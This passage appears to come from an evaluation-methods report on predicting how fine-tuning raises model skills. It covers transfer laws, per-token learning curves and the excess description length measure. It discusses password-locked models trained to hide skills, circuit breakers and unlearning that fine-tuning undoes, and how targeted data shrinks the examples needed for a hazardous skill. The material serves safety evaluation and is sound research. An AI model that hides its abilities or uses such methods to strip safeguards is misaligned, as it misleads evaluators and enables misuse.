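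A model learns nothing between repeated attempts, so they aren't training. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that training teaches a model many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. Under this proposal, some quanta help with a large share of text and others with very little, and the model learns the most useful first.

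Suppose that the kth most common quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(a+1), and that a model learns it after meeting it in m examples. A training set of D examples then teaches the quanta whose frequency is above m/D. Their number, n, grows as D^(1/(a+1)). The quanta still missing have a combined frequency proportional to n^−a, so the excess loss falls as

D^(−a/(a+1)).

With a = 1, four times as much data doubles the number of quanta learned and halves the excess loss. The excess loss follows a power law even though the model learns each quantum all at once. Novikov derives the same exponent from his model of common and rare situations. He adds that differences between learners, between situations, or between directions in the space of a model's weights can all produce the same curve, so one cannot identify the mechanism from the curve's shape alone.

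Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks of very unequal frequency. In each subtask, a small network had to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones. Loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped sharply, and rarer subtasks generally needed more data. Average loss across subtasks fell smoothly, roughly following the predicted power law.

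The pattern was less clear on real text, where Michaud and colleagues compared language models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion weights on about 10 million tokens. The loss dropped sharply at one model size for some tokens, but for most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting a token whose loss improves at several sizes takes several quanta. They concede that gradual learning may be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because they did only one run per size.

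*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory treats skills as independent, although some skills build on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. But *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) offers some support for the idea of combined quanta. Loss on an artificial task that required two quanta fell in two separate drops with a plateau between them.

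### Curves for individual items

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the best test on real text in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They pretrained language models with up to 6 billion weights in more than 110 runs and tracked the loss on individual tokens in their contexts. A typical token's loss stayed flat, fell over a short stretch of training, then levelled off. The same token's loss fell at about the same time across runs with different random seeds, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

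The loss curves for individual tokens fitted an S-shape rather than a power law, and they looked much alike once Wang and colleagues aligned them by when the drop occurred. The times of the drops roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. Combining the typical drop with this spread of times reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve.

Apart from a constant factor, the S-curve they fitted is the delayed exponential law that Evans and colleagues fitted to human practice. The falling S-curve can be written as 1/(1 + exp(r(n − n₀))), where n₀ is the time of the drop. Setting τ = exp(rn₀) turns it into τ/(τ + exp(rn)), which has the same shape as Evans and colleagues' formula. This is probably the closest match so far between the learning curves of people and models, though S-curves can fit many different datasets and neither group showed that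 people and models learn by the same process.

Training steps are a poor measure for comparing when different models acquire facts. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tracked the facts that models with 70 million and 160 million weights acquired during pretraining. A predictor based on word-sequence statistics aligned the two models' acquisition curves about three times more accurately when training progress was measured by held-out loss instead of steps.

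Fewer studies have tracked individual items during fine-tuning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of technical terms and identifiers for up to 20 passes, and recorded when the model first got each pair right and when it first forgot one it had known. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured the loss on individual examples at 39 points in each run, partly to catch examples that the model was unlearning. The quanta model doesn't account for such forgetting, because it assumes that a model keeps every quantum it learns.

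If models do learn skills separately, a smooth benchmark curve is little help in predicting when a model will learn a particular hazardous skill. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting a skill from how often it would help in the training data, but in fine-tuning the trainer chooses that frequency. For example, a skill might require 50 relevant examples. If one in 10,000 examples of general text is relevant, the model needs 500,000 examples in total, but if the trainer selects a set in which one in ten is relevant, it needs only 500. A curve measured on broad data could therefore overestimate the number of examples needed by a factor of 1,000 for someone who wants only that skill and can find relevant examples.

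### Do the old forms hold for current models?

*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the simple power law, but adds an amount to D to account for data transferred from other subjects. O'Neill and colleagues provide a partial check on newer models. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights on 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 fresh examples. Tripling the data cut the loss by about 20% on one dataset and 8% on another, and these percentages were nearly the same for all three model sizes.

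Three data sizes are too few to establish a power law. If the loss did fall toward zero as a power law, halving it would take about 30 times as much data on the first dataset and about 9,000 times as much on the second. An evaluator who used the exponent from a harmless dataset to forecast loss on a hazardous one could therefore be badly wrong, even for the same model.

Repeated examples are a bigger problem for the older formulas, because most scaling laws assume that a model sees each example once. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) criticises this assumption in laws for search models because practical fine-tuning usually repeats its data. O'Neill and colleagues found that replacing repeats with fresh examples lowered the loss in all 12 of their matched comparisons, by 16% on average. But for models trained on long worked reasoning, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling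 in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fewer examples and more passes gave better scores on hard mathematics and science questions when the number of updates was fixed.

Part of this disagreement may come from the choice of measure, since one group compared losses and the other compared scores. In O'Neill and colleagues' own results, task scores held up when data was repeated, even as the loss got worse. The two groups also used different training material. Whatever the reason for the disagreement, a small set of good examples may improve a model more than a law fitted to loss from single passes over the data would predict.

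Most direct comparisons of curve shapes use models trained from scratch. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), power laws fitted the relationship between loss and data with 50 to 100 times less squared error than exponentials in every case. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) also favours power laws over exponentials in all five of its settings, but it plots the training required against the depth of reasoning, not performance against the amount of training.

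The power law did worse in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), which trained small models on 25,000 to 3.2 million words and set its criteria for a good fit in advance. None of the main power-law fits met all the criteria. In one representative case, the power law explained 96.5% of the variation, but a log-linear curve fit better after adjusting for the number of constants. When the researchers left out one data size at a time and predicted its result from the rest, the predictions from representative fits came within two standard deviations for at most two of the eight sizes.

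None of these three works compares exponential and power laws on fine-tuning data. The success of power laws in pretraining is also weak evidence about any single skill, because pretraining loss is averaged over a vast number of tokens, and Wang and colleagues found that individual tokens follow a different curve.

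## Transfer: how much earlier training counts as practice

An evaluator cannot tell from a power law fitted to pretraining loss how much of the pretraining counts as practice for one new skill. Psychologists faced the same problem with adults, who rarely start a task knowing nothing. They use the word transfer for the effect of training in one skill on how well or how quickly a person learns or performs another, and they often measure it as savings. If a person needs ten hours to learn a task from scratch but only six after learning a related task, the savings are 40%, and the related task counted as four hours of practice.

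### Transfer in people

In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that training on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share identical elements, according to *Transfer*, a National Academies review of research on training. Many educators had thought that studying Latin and geometry strengthened the mind, like a muscle, for unrelated work. In one of Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They improved more at judging rectangles than at judging other shapes.

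The difficulty is naming the shared elements in advance. Inferring them from the transfer they are supposed to explain is circular. Mark Singley and John Anderson avoided this by writing 107 rules that could simulate editing in three text editors. Some rules applied to all three editors, some to two and some to one. People who switched editors saved time largely in line with the number of rules they had already learned.

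Taatgen (2013), in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, notes that the rules shared between text editors predicted savings of 33% for people moving from line-by-line editors to a full-screen one, but the actual savings were 62%. He explains the difference by breaking the rules into smaller steps that many tasks share, such as comparing two pieces of information. An evaluator who lists only the visible overlap between a harmless skill and a hazardous one could underestimate transfer in the same way.

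Practice on one task can also do little to improve performance on a similar-looking one. In one experiment described in the National Academies chapter, people did alphabet arithmetic with ten letters for 12 sessions of nearly 500 trials each. At first, each extra step along the alphabet added 486 milliseconds to their response time, but by the end it added only 45 milliseconds. When the experimenters switched to ten new letters, the time per step rose almost to its starting level, probably because people had memorised answers instead of getting better at counting. *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap outside the laboratory. School children did better than working children on simple abstract problems, but only 1% of the school children solved a market problem that more than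 a third of the working children solved.

Transfer between distant skills is weaker still. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, summarise an analysis of 332 samples with 21,968 participants, who trained their memory or took up activities such as video games, music or chess. Training improved closely related skills. The average gain in distant skills was 0.12 standard deviations, and it fell to zero in studies that also gave the control group an activity, once the analysts corrected for unpublished results. Most of these studies tried to raise general ability through fairly short programmes, so they are weaker evidence about years of education or about pretraining.

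Most such studies test how well people perform after the earlier training and ignore how fast they then improve. Thorndike and Woodworth conceded that practice might speed up later learning even when it didn't improve immediate performance. A 1908 experiment by Charles Judd, described in *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning*, suggests that it can. Judd had boys throw darts at an underwater target and explained to half of them how water bends light. The explanation made no significant difference at first, and the boys who had heard it pulled ahead only after Judd changed the depth of the water.

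### A transfer law for language models

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, were apparently the first to measure a language model's head start in units of data. They asked how much Python code, a common programming language, a model's earlier reading of ordinary text was worth. The measurement had three steps:

1. They trained models of many sizes from scratch on different amounts of Python and recorded the loss on Python kept out of training.
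2. They pretrained models of the same sizes on text, fine-tuned them on D_F characters of Python, and recorded the loss on the same held-out code.
3. For each fine-tuned model, they found the amount of Python that a model trained from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss. Subtracting D_F left D_T, the "effective data transferred".

This is the psychologists' savings measure, counted in characters instead of hours. When fine-tuning data were scarce, the results closely followed

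D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β,

where N is the number of weights, leaving out those that only encode tokens and their positions. For text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^α is about 9.7 and N^β is about 774. D_T is therefore 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or roughly 142 million characters, a head start of about 475 times the data supplied. The paper's plot shows a multiple nearer 1,000 for the same case, so the formula can be off by a factor of about two even within the range of the experiments. Pretraining used 24 billion characters of text, so by the formula about 170 characters of text were equivalent to one character of Python.

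The exponent β describes how the head start grows with model size. A model ten times larger gets a head start 2.4 times as large from the same pretraining. Hernandez and colleagues found the same β when they replaced half of the text with code in other programming languages, and they suggest that β depends on the type of model and the target skill but not on the earlier training.

The exponent α measures how much the head start grows with the amount of new data. After training on text alone, ten times as much Python raises D_T by a factor of only 1.5, so the ratio of D_T to D_F falls by a factor of 6.6. Hernandez and colleagues read a small α as a sign that the old and new material are close. When the earlier training included other programming languages, α fell to 0.096 and k rose to 210,000. In the worked example, that gives a head start of about 546 million characters, nearly four times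 the figure for text alone. Hernandez and colleagues had expected a larger benefit from such closely related data, and concluded that training on Python helps a model learn Python much more than training on other languages does.

Some of the head start could have come from Python already in the pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. To test this explanation, Hernandez and colleagues added that much Python to the text. If the Python already there had explained the whole head start, the effective amount should have doubled. It increased by a factor of 4.5, and they concluded that most of the head start was real transfer. However, the added Python counted for 3.5 times its own size. If the Python already in the text did the same, it could account for the whole effect while making up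 less than 0.1% of the text. A similarly small amount of hazardous material in pretraining data could give a model a head start on a hazardous skill.

The law is based on one target, Python, and it breaks down once fine-tuning data are plentiful. It also uses loss as the measure of skill. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined attempts to predict task scores from pretraining loss and found that a linear trend fit closely in only 39% of cases. A model could therefore have a large head start in loss but little or none on the test an evaluator cares about.

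### Three versions of a head start

The human power law, the rectified scaling law and the transfer law each have a term for earlier training, but the terms are not interchangeable.

| Term | Where it enters | Unit | As practice on the new skill grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (human power law) | Added to n | Trials | Stays the same |
| D_l (rectified law) | Added to D^b | Not a count; worth D_l^(1/b) examples at the start | The equivalent head start grows if b is below 1 |
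| D_T (transfer law) | Found by comparison with a model trained from scratch | Characters | Grows as D_F^0.18 for text to Python |

D_l can be converted into the same kind of quantity as D_T. Suppose that a model trained from scratch follows the rectified law with D_l set to zero and the other constants unchanged. After D_E examples its excess loss is B/D_E^b. Setting this equal to the fine-tuned model's excess, B/(D_l + D^b), gives

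D_E = (D_l + D^b)^(1/b),

and the head start is D_E − D. With the earlier invented values, D_l = 100 and b = 0.5, this comes to 10,000 + 200√D. The head start is worth 10,000 examples before fine-tuning, 12,000 after 100 examples and 30,000 after 10,000.

In both formulas for models, the head start grows during fine-tuning, whereas the human term E is fixed. One possible reason is that new examples make more of the earlier training useful. For example, a model trained on a lot of English may need some Python before its English training helps it predict what a function called "sort_names" does.

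The formulas differ most where data are scarcest. With no fine-tuning data, the transfer law gives a head start of zero, which cannot be right for a pretrained model. Hernandez and colleagues avoid this by assuming a single character of data. For a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, that yields a head start of 370 million characters, and 300 characters of Python would then multiply it by 2.8. They call the estimate speculative because it extrapolates the law down five orders of magnitude in data. It also fits poorly with the nearly flat early curves measured by Lin and colleagues, who point out that Hernandez and colleagues' smallest training sets were already too large to show this early phase.

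Earlier training may improve the best performance a model can reach through fine-tuning, as well as giving it a head start. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, studied small image-recognition models and fitted an error formula that adds separate terms for pretraining data, model size and fine-tuning data. Pretraining data had the strongest effect and fine-tuning data the weakest. Under such a formula, no amount of fine-tuning removes the error left by too little pretraining, so an evaluator who treats pretraining only as extra practice will expect too much from a poorly pretrained model with plenty of examples.

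### Why the starting score is a poor guide

The effect of earlier practice on later learning depends on the shape of the learning curve. Under the exponential law, E units of earlier practice change the gap to the ceiling from B exp(−rn) to B exp(−rE) × exp(−rn). The learner starts closer to the ceiling, but each new example still closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. If the ceiling and r are known, a forecaster can predict the rest of the curve from the starting score alone.

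A power law is less convenient because the relative learning rate, c/(n + E), shrinks as E grows. Suppose two models are each 40 points below the same ceiling, with c = 0.5. The first model's head start, E, is equivalent to 100 examples and the second's to 10,000. After 300 more examples, the first has cut its gap to 20 points and the second to 39.4. The second needs 30,000 examples to halve its gap. The starting scores are the same, so they can't be used to tell the models apart, and a margin that suits the second is far too small for the first.

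A small trial can also mislead in the other direction, by understating what more fine-tuning would achieve. If an evaluator fine-tunes the second model on 100 examples, the gap shrinks by 0.5%, which is much too little to notice on an ordinary test. With 30,000 examples, the model would gain 20 points. In the range Hernandez and colleagues tested, the transfer law similarly implies that going from 300,000 to 600,000 characters of Python raises the model's total effective data by only about 13%.

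Lin and colleagues found that, among four models, a Cerebras-GPT model with 256 million weights looked best before fine-tuning and still looked best after fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples. LaMini-GPT, with 124 million weights, did poorly on small training sets but outperformed the Cerebras model on the full set. A second or third run with a different amount of training data helps because it shows how steeply the model is improving. Hernandez and colleagues suggest a similar approach for deciding whether to collect more data, using runs on 1% and 10% of the existing data.

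### When earlier training gets in the way

Transfer can be negative, meaning that training on one task makes a second task harder to learn or perform. Hernandez and colleagues found this in their smallest models. With more than 100 million characters of Python, models with a million weights did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained on text first. The pretrained models still did worse with 10 or 100 times as much data as should have been enough to bring a model of that size close to its best performance. They called the effect ossification because pretraining may set the weights in a form that is hard to change with later training.

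They did not check whether better training settings would have helped the small models, and they acknowledge that large models may behave differently. Yang and colleagues report a related reversal in image models. Training a larger model partly to imitate a smaller one helped when pretraining data were scarce but hurt once the data exceeded a certain amount.

Neither result offers much protection against misuse. Ossification appeared in tiny models with abundant data. Someone teaching a hazardous skill would more likely have a large model and few examples, and pretraining helps most under those conditions. Human research suggests a milder limit. Taatgen cites some evidence that transfer shrinks as people become expert, since advanced skills overlap less than basic ones. The early stages of training a model to program might therefore add more to its hacking skill than the later stages.

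### Harmless training and hazardous skill

Developers train their models heavily on programming and science for commercial reasons. This matters for safety to the extent that it counts as practice at breaking into computers or making weapons. Skills can transfer strongly between programming languages. In *SecPI* (2026), researchers trained four models to write secure code using only Python problems, and all four also improved in C, C++, JavaScript and Go.

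Other skills have carried over less well. *Droid* (2025) tested software that detects AI-written code. A detector trained on C and C++ worked reasonably well on C# and Java, which have similar grammar, but detectors with no training in Python or JavaScript performed poorly on those languages. Identical elements would explain why secure coding carried over better if it depends on ideas common to every language, while detection depends on surface habits that vary between languages.

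The evidence conflicts on whether programming skill transfers to hacking. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) states flatly that training focused on code fails to transfer to security. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues raised the scores of openly available models by up to 9.9 percentage points with only 486 worked examples of security exercises. Such a gain would be surprising if training in programming had already taught the models everything in those examples, although the examples may partly have brought out skill the models already had.

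Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is evidence for much broader transfer. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train it on security tasks, and its security skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in controlled tests. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner tasks.

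Nobody has reported results for an otherwise identical model trained without the coding practice, so this was not an experiment. The model's pretraining text probably also included plenty of writing about security, even if no later training tasks did. Still, both sides can be right. The models in the 2025 work had at most 32 billion weights, and if head starts grow with size as they did for Python, a model 100 times larger would get nearly six times the head start from the same earlier training. In that case, a null result in a small model is poor evidence that a large one will gain nothing.

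There is less evidence for biology. Harmless and hazardous laboratory work presumably share many elements, which would favour transfer, but a model that improves at biology in general may not improve at every task. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that, for models trained on written descriptions of molecules, pretraining loss fell steadily with more data and larger models, but in some settings it did not predict results on later tasks.

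Even weak transfer can use up a margin when the harmless training set is large. The earlier model with a 90% ceiling needed about 8,700 hazardous examples to cross its threshold. If a harmless example teaches a hundredth as much as a hazardous one, 870,000 harmless examples would have the same effect. This assumes the harmless data can teach every part of the skill. If the data cover only the elements that the harmless and hazardous tasks share, as Thorndike and Woodworth's theory implies, progress stops once the model has mastered those, possibly below the threshold. An evaluator could estimate how many harmless examples equal one hazardous example by taking copies of a model from before and after a round of ordinary training, fine-tuning both on the same proxy task, and comparing how many examples each needs to reach a given score.

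## Skills already present and skills that must be taught

Two models can have the same starting score for different reasons. Suppose each scores 25% on a four-choice biology test, which is no better than guessing. The first model's pretraining data included plenty of biology, but its developer later trained it not to use that knowledge. The second model's data included none. Ten examples might be enough to elicit most of the first model's skill, while the second would have to be taught the subject, which might take many thousands.

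Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to hide certain skills by imitating a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often brought out the hidden skills in full.

Some hidden skills are harder to bring out. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared several elicitation methods. Many of them worked on password-locked models that answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen topics. When it hid an ability to write code, only fine-tuning or training the model not to refuse recovered that ability. An evaluator who had tried only better prompts would have concluded that the model couldn't write the code.

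### Savings

Ebbinghaus faced a similar problem when he studied his own memory. Some time after learning a list of syllables, he could no longer recite it, and a recall test could not distinguish that list from one he had never seen. He therefore learned the list again and calculated the savings, the measure that studies of transfer apply to two different tasks:

savings = (first learning − relearning) / first learning.

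If someone needs 20 readings to learn a list and 5 to relearn it, the savings are 75%, even if they could recall none of it in between. Because the list is the same both times, the savings measure how much of it they retained.

An evaluator can count the examples a model needs to learn a skill in fine-tuning, which corresponds to relearning. But nobody recorded how many examples the model needed to learn the skill in pretraining, if it learned it at all. One substitute for that missing count is the number of examples needed by a similar model that was never trained on the material. Such models are expensive to make, though some of the experiments below include them.

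### Measuring what a model absorbs

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that needs no second model. The evaluator records the loss on each training example just before the model trains on it, adds up these losses, and subtracts the loss that remains at the end:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L.

EDL is the excess description length, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i when it first appears in training, and L is the average loss on new examples after training. Later passes over the data add nothing to the sum, but they can lower L.

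The result is easiest to read in bits, which means calculating loss as −log₂ p instead of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. If p is 1/8, the loss is 3 bits.

The name comes from data compression. In the standard illustration, two people have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only one has the answers. She sends the answers one at a time in a code based on the model's predictions, so an answer takes more bits the less the model expected it. After each answer, both people train their copies on it. The sum of the losses is the length of her whole message. The subtracted term, n × L, is the length of a message answering n new questions if both people already had the trained model. The difference is the information from the training answers that helps the model predict new ones.

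EDL subtracts the loss that the model would still have on new questions, so memorisation doesn't count as skill. Suppose someone assigns answers at random from eight options. The model's loss is 3 bits on each of 1,000 examples when it first sees them, or 3,000 bits in total. Even if it then memorises every answer, its loss on new questions would still be 3 bits, so the EDL is 3,000 − 1,000 × 3 = 0.

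### One case of elicitation and one of teaching

A model may already know eight ways to answer a type of question but not which one the test calls for. If the eight ways always give different answers and the model gives each a probability of 1/8, its loss is 3 bits. The first example rules out seven of them, which reduces the loss to zero. The EDL after one example is 3 − 1 × 0 = 3 bits. It is still 3 bits after 100 examples, because the other 99 add no loss.

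If the answers were only yes or no, each would supply at most one bit on average, so the model would need about three well-chosen examples to reach the same total of 3 bits. Donoway and colleagues suggest that a single yes-or-no answer can settle which of many rules applies, and that can happen when the answer is surprising.

Another model must learn 1,000 separate facts. Each question is about one fact chosen at random and has eight possible answers, so this model also starts with a loss of 3 bits and gets one question in eight right. Each example teaches it only one fact. 1,000 examples cover about 632 of the facts, since some facts repeat. Each of these adds 3 bits of loss the first time it appears and none after that, for a total of 1,896 bits. The 368 facts not covered leave an average loss of 1.104 bits on new questions, or 1,104 bits over 1,000 questions. Subtracting this from the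 total gives an EDL of about 790 bits.

| Training examples | Elicitation: total bits | Elicitation: bits per example | Teaching: total bits | Teaching: bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 14 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 790 | 0.79 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 0.0015 | 1,780 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.0003 | 3,000 | 0.30 |

The bits a model absorbs per example fall from the start if it already has the skill and only needs it elicited, whereas if the skill must be taught, they rise until the model has seen about 1.8 examples per fact. They then fall as new examples increasingly repeat what the model knows. The total number of bits absorbed doesn't reliably distinguish the two cases early on, because after ten examples the model that needs only elicitation has absorbed more than the model that must be taught.

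On a plot of loss against examples, EDL is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. Dividing that area by the total fall in loss gives roughly the number of examples the learning takes. The loss of both models eventually falls from 3 bits to almost zero, so this number is 3/3 = 1 for elicitation and 3,000/3 = 1,000 for teaching.

### Experiments on elicitation and teaching

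Real models show the same two patterns, at least on fairly simple tasks. Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with models of 1 to 14 billion weights from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories families. As the training set grew, the bits absorbed per token fell steadily if the model already had the skill, but rose at first if it didn't. When the researchers shuffled the answers among the questions, EDL fell almost to zero, as expected.

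In the most convincing of these experiments, researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then fine-tuned it on the target task. The earlier training cut the information needed for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100 and changed the curve from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. This is better evidence than a comparison of two different models, which could differ in many ways besides the skill. The result also means that a developer can turn a task that needed teaching into one that needs only elicitation by training the model on a related skill.

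*Bits That Count* extends the measurements to reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to unlock much of the performance a model could reach. Teaching a model to reach comparable performance took orders of magnitude more information.

Elicitation also requires changing very few of a model's weights. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned only a small, randomly chosen set of weights and measured how much of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one this closed. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship, but its horizontal axis is the number of weights trained, so it is not a learning curve.

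People who want to change few weights often use LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights called an adapter. Donoway and colleagues report that adapters start to do worse than full fine-tuning when the model absorbs more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight in elicitation, or about 1 bit in teaching. By those figures, the 3-bit case above would need 30 to 300 trained weights, and the 3,000-bit case up to about 3,000.

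It is still unclear why the limit is so much lower for elicitation. Limited storage capacity is unlikely to be the reason, because *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that a fully fine-tuned model can store about 3.95 bits per weight, at least 40 times the elicitation limit.

Two smaller results support the same conclusion. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) tested how many independent directions of change a network needs to learn. A small pretrained language model needed only 0.43–0.62% of those available, compared with 14–32% for networks trained from scratch. But the networks and tasks differed, and the paper warns against applying the result to large models. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 worked examples of reasoning restored substantial reasoning performance in a model with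 32 billion weights. The same training helped versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights only slightly or made them worse, probably because only the large model already had the skill.

### Models that never read the material

Some doubt remains about whether a model lacked a skill, because few people know exactly what was in its pretraining text. Researchers can remove most of this doubt by training a model from scratch without the relevant text and comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained with that text included.

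In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion weights, all with the same design and each on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents on biology that might bear on weapons. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. The researchers then gave the models a multiple-choice proxy test.

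A model could score 46% on the ordinary version of the test by always choosing the longest answer, and O'Brien and colleagues had trained their unfiltered model only until it scored 50%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version, and their general abilities did not measurably suffer.

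O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this training through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the longest runs in the study. Developers had previously relied on safeguards added after pretraining, and other researchers had consistently undone those within several hundred steps or fewer.

The filtered models still did well when a prompt included a passage containing the answer, because they could read and use facts they had not learned. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped against such prompts, but no combination of defences the researchers tried withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

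Three hundred million tokens is a small amount, about 1/1,800 of what the models were pretrained on, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, and cite a cost of more than $200,000 for producing the proxy questions and accompanying texts. This is another reason to measure training by the number of examples when a model lacks a skill. The experiments covered only one size of model and one kind of knowledge.

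A finer filter can leave a model with even less relevant knowledge to build on. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in because its models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous skills. It compared removing whole medical documents with removing only the medical tokens, wherever they appeared. If a document about farming contains a few sentences on disease, a document filter must either keep those sentences or remove the whole text.

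On medical text, the largest model trained with token removal had the same loss as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. This compute slowdown grew with model size under both methods. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical examinations, with little or no drop in scores in other subjects.

The 7,000-fold figure compares pretraining runs, so it does not measure how much work it would take to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The figure is also probably an extrapolation. Compute in training runs like these grows roughly with the square of model size, so the smallest unfiltered model used only about 900 times less compute than the largest. To reach 7,000, the researchers would have had to extend the curve of loss against compute beyond the models they trained.

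### Knowledge suppressed after training

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a model by training it further. Rathi and Radford compared one of the best such methods with filtering the training data. They fine-tuned each model on medical text until its loss matched that of an ordinary, unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the unlearned model.

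These figures can be used to calculate roughly what Ebbinghaus called savings, if we treat the filtered model's training as first learning and the unlearned model's as relearning. The savings are 1 − 1/13, or about 92%, so by this measure the unlearning method had removed very little of the knowledge.

Before fine-tuning, the unlearned model had a substantially higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, so an evaluator would have judged it to have the least medical knowledge. But during fine-tuning its loss fell steeply almost at once, while the filtered models' loss fell gradually. The problem also gets worse with size. Larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, and this ratio fell faster with size for unlearning than for filtering.

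The savings depend on how much the comparison model already knows. The model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model, a saving of 33%. Some medical text presumably remained in the documents the filter kept, so the model trained on them also started with some medical knowledge.

That small difference is hard to reconcile with the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who also filtered whole documents and found that filtering was more than ten times as resistant as safeguards added after training. The two groups used different safeguards, subjects and model sizes. They also used different stopping points, as one relied on test scores and the other trained until the loss fully matched that of an unfiltered model. Both found that suppressed knowledge returns faster than missing knowledge can be taught, but how much faster is uncertain.

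O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on ordinary text unrelated to biology. This quickly undid circuit breaking, and the circuit-broken models scored higher on the biology questions. The filtered models' scores did not change. Because the text contained no biology, the higher scores must have come from knowledge the circuit-broken models already had.

### What the start of a learning curve can show

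An evaluator could use these results by fine-tuning copies of a model on, say, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 examples of a harmless proxy task and calculating the EDL per example for each copy. If the EDL per example falls from the beginning and the score jumps, the model probably had the skill already, and its score after fine-tuning is a better estimate of its present ability than its score before. If the EDL per example rises at first, the model has to learn at least part of the skill, and forecasting the rest of the learning curve makes sense.

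Two easy checks would make the result more trustworthy. Shuffling the answers should bring the EDL close to zero. Fine-tuning on unrelated text should leave the score unchanged if the model lacks the skill, so a large rise would reveal that the skill was already present. No rise is weaker evidence that the skill is absent, because unrelated text may fail to bring out a hidden skill.

EDL is hard to estimate from small samples. In the case with 1,000 facts, the true EDL is 0.15 bits after 10 examples and 14 bits after 100. If the evaluator measures the final loss on 400 questions, chance alone typically shifts the estimate by about 0.7 bits after 10 examples and 8 bits after 100. A single run therefore can't measure the early rise reliably, so the evaluator would have to repeat each run with different examples.

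A fast early drop in loss can also be misleading. A model's loss may be several bits per answer higher only because it writes a full sentence where the test expects a letter. It learns the format within a few examples, and the loss drops just as it would if the model had the skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

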